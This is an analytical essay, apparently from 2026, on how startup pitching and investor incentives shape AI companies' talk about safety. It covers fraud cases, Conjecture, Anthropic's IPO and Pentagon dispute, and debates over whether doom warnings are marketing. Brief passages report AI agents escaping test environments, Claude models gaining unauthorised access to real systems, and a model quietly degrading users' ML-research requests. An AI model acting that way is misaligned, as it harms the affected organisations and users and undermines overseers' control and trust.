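Other research on delivery is mixed. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *The Key to Attracting Venture Capitalists* reports that in 12 studies run by Chia-Jung Tsay, investors were best at guessing who had won pitch competitions when they saw silent images of the founders. But National Mortgage Professional's *Entrepreneurs Should Emphasize Expertise Over Enthusiasm* describes a study of 182 videos on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with 1,811 potential investors taking part. Dong Liu, one of the researchers,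 said that people who think a founder is trying to impress them doubt that the proposal is rigorous. Enthusiasm may therefore work only while it seems sincere, and founders who practise it may also learn to hide that they have practised.

### From optimism to fraud

How much investors can learn from a founder's claims depends on what happens to founders who lie. US law forbids securities fraud at both private and public companies, but *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020) argues that private companies face much weaker checks. Public companies must publish regular financial reports, which analysts study and shareholders can use in lawsuits. A private company negotiates with each investor over what to disclose. Investors in one of Uber's late funding rounds reportedly received no financial information beyond a list of risks.

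Private companies are also under pressure to exaggerate, because many are close to running out of money and need a new funding round every one to two years. A consultant who investigates startups for investors estimated that three-quarters of the 150 early-stage companies he had examined had given investors misleading or deliberately incomplete information. Investors may have hired him when they already had doubts, so the share among all early-stage companies could be lower. Pollman says nobody can know how common fraud is in private companies.

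Founders can fake even costly signals. Hampton Creek, which sold egg-free mayonnaise, faked traction by secretly buying large amounts of its own products from supermarkets, then raised venture capital on the sales figures. This was worthwhile because the investment was far larger than the amount the company spent on the products.

When the blood-testing company Theranos exaggerated to investors, it also put patients at risk. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, when the company had barely $100,000. Its own devices gave patients unreliable results. Many venture capitalists declined to invest after Holmes refused to explain the technology, which suggests that ordinary checks can work. She still raised over $700 million, much of it from wealthy people outside the venture industry. In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

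In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 550 fraud cases against venture-backed startups, leaving out those that courts had dismissed. To compare companies under similar scrutiny, they also looked at those that had recently gone public. Companies with venture backing were 4.8 percentage points more likely than the others to face a shareholder class action within two years of listing. The gap appeared only among companies that listed from 2013 onward, when investors were giving founders more control.

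Startups were about half as likely to commit fraud when investors controlled the board as when founders controlled it. The founders' age, education and experience predicted almost none of the fraud. Fraud was also more common among startups that first raised money when valuations in their industry were high, as they have been in AI. These are correlations, and they can't identify which startups are dishonest.

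Dyck and colleagues also followed the accused founders for six years and found that they started as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders with no fraud case against them. If investors don't punish lying, founders' claims are less reliable signals. Courts may punish some of the lying instead. *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein, 2026) describes new research by Abe Cable and Emily Strauss showing that lawsuits involving venture capitalists are much more common than most people assume.

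Such cases now often involve claims about AI. Nisli (2026) calls the AI label a "pricing mechanism" because startups can raise their valuations by exaggerating what their technology does. Lawyers call this "AI washing".

In April 2025, US authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with lying to investors about its AI. The authorities alleged that the false claims had helped Nate raise about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing” with charges against technology* (2025). Saniger had said that the app used AI to work "like magic" (Leiva, 2025). Prosecutors alleged that workers in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, much like the hidden staff in the hospital example.

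Other cases against AI companies involve more familiar kinds of alleged fraud. PYMNTS's *SEC, US Attorney Charge Joonko Founder Ilit Raz With Fraud* reports allegations that Raz, whose company sold recruitment software, invented customers and revenue and forged bank statements for a suspicious investor. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against two former executives of the education company iLearningEngines, mainly over statements about its finances. None of these companies trained frontier models, and none of the charges concerned claims about safety.

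Fraud law is stricter about present facts than about forecasts. According to National Law Review, an enthusiastic forecast may be lawful if the founder presents it as a forecast, but a false revenue figure isn't. Much of what an AI company says about danger concerns systems that don't exist yet. A founder who is too confident that future models will be safe is probably making a forecast, so fraud law may do little to discourage that overconfidence.

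### Conjecture's two audiences

Conjecture is a useful test case because safety was its stated purpose. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the London company in late 2021 to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and grew from four employees to at least 22. It also hoped to raise money from donors and investors who cared mainly about AI safety, so it had to appeal to two groups of funders with different interests.

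In 2023, two anonymous critics from the alignment field published a long assessment of Conjecture. They worried that Leahy, the chief executive, would tell each audience whatever it found most compelling. They cited a safety researcher who recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors that the company was very interested in making products, even though its main focus was safety. The critics also said they had heard that Conjecture overstated its standing among safety researchers when it spoke to governments. They gave no more details because their sources had asked for confidentiality.

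Anyone could check some of their other complaints. They thought Conjecture presented speculative research with too much confidence and had hired quickly before it had promising results. They also feared that investors would push the company towards products that advanced AI capabilities.

Conjecture's leaders published a reply calling the assessment a "hit piece". They said it contained inaccuracies and criticised strategies the company had abandoned. They also said they couldn't respond properly to private conversations whose details the critics had obscured. They didn't specifically address the claim about investors. They agreed that their research output had been weak, which they had already said publicly. They offered to debate anyone, and to publish their past discussions with funders if the other participants consented.

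In their reply, Conjecture's leaders also disputed that investors drive the race to build more powerful AI, saying that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to. If they are right, changing what founders say to investors would do little to change what the companies build.

One outside researcher disagreed with the critics about the investors. He had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe and that the investors knew what they were funding. The critics replied that they were accusing Leahy only of giving the impression that products came first, not of hiding the alignment work. The researcher accepted that he couldn't tell who was right.

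Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the pitches. Even on the critics' account, Leahy may have said nothing false. Conjecture did want to make products. It released a transcription tool in early 2023, and the critics estimated that about a third of its staff worked on products. A founder can accurately tell investors about the products and donors about the research. The risk is that investors and donors each expect the company to put their interests first if the two conflict.

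### What could carry over to talk of danger

The following list is inference, because nobody has traced a habit from founders' pitches to how an AI company discusses safety risk. Founders of frontier AI companies may have learned different habits, since many came from research laboratories and Anthropic's first backers included major donors to safety research.

- Confidence has the most support, because investors favoured positive pitches and gave more money to founders who answered worries with opportunities. A founder with this habit might respond in the same way when a regulator asks how a model could fail, and the regulator would learn little about the danger.
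- A large vision counted as promotion talk in the competition study, and it suits funds that depend on one enormous success. At an AI company it could lead founders to dwell on curing diseases and say little about failures. It could equally lead them to talk about catastrophe and neglect smaller harms that are already happening.
- Rapid growth is a better signal than either of these, because users and revenue are harder to fake than optimism. But it is a signal of demand. A founder who is used to citing growth as proof of quality might also cite it as proof of safety, although a product can win millions of users before anyone discovers a serious flaw.
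- Speed has the least support. None of these studies measured whether investors reward founders for moving fast, though frequent funding rounds give founders a reason to show quick progress. If the habit does carry over, a company might describe a long safety test as a delay it needs to excuse, even when the test has found something important.

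## Do investors punish caution or reward it?

Even if founders learned no bad habits from pitching, AI companies could still neglect safety, because careful companies might run out of money. But careful companies might instead do better, if customers and staff prefer them. Both views have serious supporters, who assume that investors mostly want profit but disagree about whether caution increases or reduces it.

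### The growth-pressure argument

The argument that investors punish caution rests on the cost of frontier models. Only cloud companies and very large investors can pay for them, and these funders have several AI companies to choose from. If one company holds back a finished model because it might harm outsiders, its investors could earn more by backing a rival that releases at once. The cautious company then can't afford to train its next model and falls behind. After a few rounds of this, only companies that maximise profit remain at the frontier, whatever their founders intended.

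Founders can also decide to skip safety tests without an investor telling them to. They may believe that they need the most capable models to do useful safety research and to recruit the best researchers. Staying at the frontier takes money, so they can start to see fundraising as a safety measure in itself.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that investors "have priced speed, not risk" and that their money "will not let the companies slow down either". It attributes this to the size of the companies' bills rather than to greed, citing an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic made deals for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026.

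Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google alone average about $2 billion a month until 2036, and it would owe this money even if it stopped training new models. It could still sell its existing models during a pause, so not all of the money would be wasted. But it signed these contracts expecting to grow, and a long pause would make them harder to pay for.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI, argues in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. A stock market listing could add to the pressure. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, analysts might consider Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, even if Anthropic had made the right call.

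The bills show how much Anthropic needs growth, but not how investors would treat a delay. A funding round that failed because investors thought a company was too careful would be better evidence. Outsiders would struggle to spot one, since companies rarely publicise being turned down.

### A $5 million bet on speed

An investor can want a company to move faster than is good for everyone else. In an invented example, an investor has a $5 million stake in an AI company, which will either return $150 million, 30 times its cost, or become worthless. If the company tests its new model fully before launch, the chance of that return is 10%. A faster launch would beat competitors to market and raise the chance to 12%, but it would also bring a 1% chance that the model causes $10 billion of harm to people outside the company.

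| | Cautious launch | Fast launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a $150 million payout | 10% | 12% |
| Average value of the stake | $15 million | $18 million |
| Chance of $10 billion of harm | 0% | 1% |
| Average harm to outsiders | $0 | $100 million |

The fast launch is worth $3 million more to the investor and costs outsiders $100 million on average. Lawsuits wouldn't change the investor's mind. Even if the disaster always struck a company that was about to succeed, and wiped out the stake, the chance of a payout would fall only from 12% to 11%. The stake would still be worth $16.5 million on average, compared with $15 million for the slower launch.

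Even an extra 0.03% chance of the disaster, or about one in 3,300, would cost outsiders as much as the investor gains. Probably no safety test could tell a risk that small from no risk at all.

The example leaves out the benefits outsiders get from speed. If an earlier launch gave customers $200 million of value they would otherwise have missed, society would gain on average despite the risk. The example also assumes that speed raises the chance of success. If careful testing won enough customers to raise that chance to 13%, the investor would choose the cautious launch out of self-interest.

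### The case that caution pays

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a reputation for safety brings in customers. The investment firm InterCapital agrees, and says Anthropic has become the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, "where governance and explainability are screened at procurement". It credits Anthropic's published safety research, its status as a public benefit corporation (whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose) and the trust that helps choose its board. This is an investment firm's commentary rather than a survey of buyers, and the defence example is weak because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier.

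Caution could also help companies hire and keep researchers. Those who worry about AI may prefer a careful employer, and may leave one that disappoints them. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety testing, stayed despite estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.

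Regulators might inspect a careful company less often, and insurers might charge its customers less. But insurance policies cap payouts, so insurers have little reason to care how far a disaster's damage exceeds the cap. Lower premiums would therefore reward companies much more for preventing ordinary accidents than for preventing catastrophes.

### What business customers pay for

Most independent accounts of Anthropic's success don't mention caution. Axios attributed the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Those customers may have chosen Anthropic for its safety record or because it built good tools for programmers.

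The data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 in June 2026. It gave the most weight to revenue quality and the rest to capital efficiency, governance, computing supply and the company's ability to hold off competitors. Safety was not a separate category, though it could have affected several of these. PitchBook estimated that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that the customers it had a year earlier were spending at least 40% more in total, even after subtracting lost revenue from those who had left. That growth suggests customers were satisfied, but the estimates don't show whether safety was a reason.

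Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* names reliability, security and business value as the issues for companies that adopt AI. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent account balances or leak customers' records, because either failure would hurt the bank. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a terrorist make a pathogen, because that would protect its competitors just as much, and the bank would get the same protection if somebody else paid.

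Work on reliability overlaps with work on preventing catastrophe. Models that follow instructions exactly or resist hackers are more useful to a bank and less dangerous to everyone else. Customers will pay for that work, but they are less likely to accept a six-month delay while researchers look for dangers that mostly threaten other people.

Some customers object to caution. In June 2026, users discovered that Anthropic's model Fable 5 was quietly downgrading some requests for help with building frontier language models. After a backlash, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would show users when this happened, but it kept the restriction. The restriction wasn't purely a safety measure, since Anthropic imposed it partly because its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones.

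The complaints continued with a later version, Fable 5.2. Pietro Schirano, a software developer, wrote in November that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research, and that he had built a tool to send such work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company didn't degrade answers about AI research when customers used the model, but had limited some research skills during training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). One developer's complaint proves little about customers in general, but Schirano could switch easily, and a company that restricts its models risks losing users who can do the same.

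### Investors who own everything else

The investor in the $5 million example bears none of the harm to outsiders. A large pension fund or index fund would bear some of it, because it owns small parts of thousands of other companies. Finance writers call such funds universal owners. Suppose one held the $5 million stake and 4% of everything the disaster would damage. With the fast launch, it would gain $3 million on the stake but lose $4 million on its other holdings, so it would prefer the cautious launch. The same would be true if it owned any share above 3%.

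Investors with stakes in several AI companies have another reason to dislike a race. ICONIQ, which has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, gains much more when the whole industry grows than when one of the two takes customers from the other, so it has little reason to want either to cut corners to win those customers.

Funds with holdings across the economy, including GIC and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, have invested in Anthropic, but the arithmetic probably overstates their interest in caution. Much of the harm from a disaster, such as deaths and lost wages, would never appear in company profits. If only a fifth of the harm appeared there, the fund with the 4% share would lose $0.8 million through its other holdings, so it would prefer speed. Fund managers may also fear lagging behind other funds more than a crash that would hit all funds.

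When a pension fund invests through a venture firm, the firm's general partners make the investment decisions. Their share of the profit depends on the venture fund's returns, so they lose nothing when a disaster damages the pension fund's other investments.

### Racing without venture money

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs don't have venture investors, yet they don't obviously move more slowly than companies that do, which suggests that venture investors may not be the main cause of the rush. Axios wrote that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Conjecture's leaders also blamed the race on what AI companies want to build rather than on their investors.

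This counts against blaming venture capital in particular, but investors may still share the blame. Alphabet's shareholders also want growth, and Google may have sped up because OpenAI, which took venture money, released ChatGPT first. Rosenbacke and colleagues think countries face the same problem as companies, since each can slow itself down but not the others. If that is right, an investor who persuaded one company to slow down might only help a less careful rival overtake it.

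### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 Anthropic accepted a dispute with the Pentagon, one of its largest potential customers, rather than drop two limits on the use of its models. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

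The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and use emergency powers to force the company to drop the limits. Anthropic replied that it could not in good conscience agree. In late February the Pentagon applied the label, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. SAN reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

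Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal grounds to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made on the other ground. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

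The Pentagon contract was worth about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had reached $47 billion by May. The full cost was probably higher, because some defence contractors may have stopped using Claude altogether to avoid trouble. Anthropic couldn't have known in February how far the government would go, so it risked more than it has lost so far.

The dispute didn't deter investors, who raised their valuation of Anthropic from $380 billion earlier in February to $965 billion in May. The dispute was still in court in November, when Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Lichtenberg gives a higher figure of $1.5 trillion. In June, SAN had suggested that a premium valuation at the IPO would mean the market "prefers safety over speed".

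Anthropic's valuation can't show whether investors rewarded it for the dispute. Its annualized revenue had grown from $10 billion to $47 billion in a year, which could explain the whole rise. The dispute could even have lowered the valuation. If it had cut the May figure by 10%, Anthropic would otherwise have been worth about $1.07 trillion, and outsiders couldn't have detected the loss.

Investors seemed just as untroubled when Anthropic's caution failed. After OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had broken out of their test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Its valuation still rose by at least a third between May and November. Anyone who thinks the rise after the Pentagon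 dispute was a reward for caution would have to explain why investors paid more after these failures too. (Some may have given Anthropic credit for looking for the incidents and disclosing them.)

The dispute may still have helped Anthropic as a costly signal. Few companies would take on the Pentagon to prove they have principles, so a bank that watched the dispute might trust Anthropic's other promises more. But if the new customers brought in more than the Pentagon had paid, a company with no principles could have gained from taking the same stand.

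The two limits also concerned what a customer could do with a finished model. Anthropic could keep them without delaying a model or falling behind a rival, and the growth-pressure argument is strongest when caution requires a company to accept such a setback.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

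The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. It made three more specific charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to stock market investors as a core advantage.
- In February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

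The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, also signed. So did Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator who now runs a fund for AI safety companies, and Connor Leahy, Conjecture's former chief executive. Some signatories have their own AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The group is so mixed that it's unclear from a signature whether the signer mainly objects to Anthropic's carelessness, its lobbying or its power.

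Anthropic had responded to a similar charge in September, after Coxon resigned. A spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its safety framework. Its response doesn't address the charge of racing, because a company can have the best safeguards in an industry that is moving too fast.

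The signatories' complaint partly supports the view that caution benefits a company, because safety branding could attract investors and staff only if some of them valued safety. But if people outside a company can't tell real caution from branding, the reward goes to whichever company looks most careful, and investors have no reason to fund caution that nobody sees.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic is now giving up even the "veneer of safety" that it used to market itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with good decisions, some of them "at substantial cost", but calls others deeply disappointing. Anthropic's mixed record is hard to fit with either the view that investors punish caution or the view that they reward it.

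The statement had no obvious effect on the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 the next day, slipped back, and closed 17% above the IPO price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). But the critics' main complaints were already public, so investors who agreed with them could have decided weeks earlier not to buy.

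### How to tell the two views apart

An experiment like the one on AngelList could test what customers value. Researchers would show purchasing managers descriptions of AI models and randomly vary the price, error rate, security record and amount of testing for catastrophic dangers. If managers paid extra for fewer errors but nothing for the testing, customers would be rewarding only caution that protects them.

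Investors' records would help too. A venture firm's notes might show that its partners lowered an offer or decided not to invest after a company postponed a model for safety reasons, or that they offered more because the founders seemed careful. Valuations alone can't show this, because they reflect all of an investor's reasons at once.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could measure how the price moves when the company unexpectedly delays a model. A delay can reflect a bad model rather than caution, so they would need to compare delays that outside evaluators attribute to danger with delays for ordinary technical faults. If the price fell equally after both, investors would be punishing delays whatever the reason.

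A safety failure that hurt only outsiders and led to no lawsuits would be even more informative. If customers value caution for its own sake, some should leave, and the share price should fall. The price should barely move if investors are like the one with the $5 million stake.

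## Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Investors who won't fund caution might still fund a company whose technology sounds dangerous. AI companies have warned for years that their products could destroy humanity, and critics have long suspected that the warnings help sell those products. The suspicion grew in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a week of public alarm. That Saturday, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. All three ran companies that had just listed their shares or were planning to.

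The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the critics' accusation and calls them all "clearly false". The versions rest on different premises, so one could be true while the others are false.

### Danger as proof of power

One version of the claim is that the warnings are advertising. Customers who hear that a company is building a machine that could wipe out humanity conclude that it must be extraordinarily capable, and so can also do their routine office work. On this account, customers and investors then pay more, and the company keeps issuing warnings because it knows they have this effect.

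In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball accepts much of this argument. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that talk of extinction supports the myth. But he doesn't accuse the men of lying, because they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

In his essay, Ball presents the extinction story as something the AI industry imposed on everyone else. But he also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's regular warnings, and neither man was selling AI.

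Danger is also weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems, because a model that nobody can control may not do what customers ask. Warning that a model can't be controlled is therefore a poor way to sell it as office software.

### Distraction from present harms

Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction draws the limited attention of the public and lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, such as biased software and data centres' water use. This benefits AI companies, the argument goes, because addressing those harms would cost them money.

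This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for the left-leaning site The Intercept, Lennard (2026) makes her argument "regardless" of what executives believe. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the September warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint from 2023, when *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

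*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They tested whether warnings of existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

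The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they read.

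These results are evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes people worry less about other problems. They are weaker evidence about lawmakers and editors, who have limited room for hearings and stories. A newspaper could run a story about extinction instead of an investigation of biased software, leaving its readers unaware of the bias.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Alexander considers the most popular version to be regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. On this view, large companies spread fear so that voters will demand rules, which large companies can afford to follow more easily than small ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.04% of its annualized revenue as of May 2026, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would have to close.

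Some investors share this view. In *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, Harrison (2025), a general partner at the venture firm Contrary, calls much of the talk about safety an attempt to protect large companies from competition. He quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in February 2025 that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, the government should ask whom those rules benefit.

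David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has helped direct the Trump administration's AI policy, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that when the company's leaders called for a slowdown a year later, he asked why they needed the government's permission.

The companies usually answer that any company that slows down alone will lose its place to a rival. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, accepted that either everyone races or everyone slows. But he pointed out to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that the companies had not announced a halt to training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down".

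Conservative and left-wing critics share some of Sacks's suspicion. In the conservative Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) writes in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need to capture the rules because it created them. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* for saying that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. His position shows that someone can distrust the companies' proposals and still want strict rules.

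The accusers have financial interests too. Contrary invests in startups, and those startups would gain if governments dismissed calls for costly rules. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, reports that Sacks has extensive AI investments. If a financial interest alone discredited the warnings, it would also discredit these accusations.

It is more useful to look at the rules a company asks for. Compliance costs that are the same for every company would hurt startups most, as in the $20 million example. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would burden Anthropic but not its smallest rivals.

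### Are outsiders just as worried?

Alexander first argues that experts with no stake in AI companies are just as concerned as those who work there. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

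The survey's 2023 round gave similar but slightly lower figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research. Evidently, many of these experts take the danger seriously but don't accept everything they hear about it.

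The survey shows that worry is common outside the companies. But Alexander's figures combine company staff and academics, so they don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned". Worried researchers may also be more willing to fill in such a survey.

Concern seems to have grown since the 2023 survey, in which only about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys may have asked different questions, though.

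Another survey complicates the appeal to experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least are the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who read about the subject.

Alexander also points to people who left AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, quit Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of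 losing control of AI in the very near term.

Kokotajlo was risking his own OpenAI shares, so he had little reason to boost their price. His willingness to risk them is good evidence that he meant what he said, although it can't show that he was right.

Financial interest doesn't reliably predict what AI experts say, either. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. A cynic could explain both Amodei's warnings and LeCun's reassurances equally well as attempts to sell AI, which suggests that this explanation is too easy to apply.

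### Warnings that came before the companies

Second, Alexander argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His best example is Amodei. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. The record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that AI developers might neglect safety in an arms race, and that he hoped they would cooperate.

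Other leaders' records fit the argument less neatly:

- Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He co-founded OpenAI sixteen months later, but by 2014 he had already invested in DeepMind.
- Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At the time he ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and OpenAI's launch was ten months away.
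- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and his well-known public warnings came later. His co-founder Shane Legg had discussed the danger in his doctoral thesis in 2008.

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three already ran AI companies by then, so their signatures don't support Alexander's argument about timing.

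The early statements make it hard to believe that Amodei, Altman or Musk invented the fear to support a share price. But each could still have chosen later when to express it, and how strongly, based on what was useful to him.

Altman's early warning may also have helped raise money to found OpenAI. In May 2015, before the company existed, he told Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI and that somebody other than Google should develop it first. The email later became public through a lawsuit. Musk was already worried about AI and became one of OpenAI's main early donors.

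### Would the plot make sense?

Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells voters its product might kill them invites lawsuits, hostile laws and perhaps a ban. It also gives its own researchers a reason to resign.

An anecdote from OpenAI counts against the idea that the warnings were a sales pitch. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that AI developers form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker, in an account Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman couldn't see how this would help and kept asking "how do we raise more money?" If the warnings had been a commercial plan, Brockman should have liked the proposal. But this is one man's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, and OpenAI was then a small nonprofit with little to gain from regulation.

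This is Alexander's weakest argument, because companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and this one would be foolish only if the warnings lost companies more money than they brought in. That depends on how customers and investors react.

### Sincere warnings can still pay

The debate over whether these warnings are marketing conflates three questions: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the warning helps to raise money, and whether investors choose founders who already talk this way. Alexander's evidence is mostly about sincerity, but Lennard's argument doesn't depend on whether Amodei means what he says.

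Cybersecurity offers the clearest case of a warning that could be both honest and profitable. OpenAI raised alarm after a hack involving its systems and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its concern may well have been genuine, but *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) says the resulting panic was good for sales of cyber-defence tools. Altman was already selling such tools. On the day OpenAI released its Astra model, Brockman led a separate session on what it could do in cybersecurity.

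Customers had a practical reason to listen to the warnings. Erik Bernhardsson, who co-founded the computing company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that attackers could now exploit some security weaknesses within hours. Modal was using AI models to replace some of the work of expensive security consultants.

Warnings about hacking probably lead to more sales than warnings about the end of the world, because customers pay mostly for protection that benefits themselves. Treating every warning as marketing ignores this difference.

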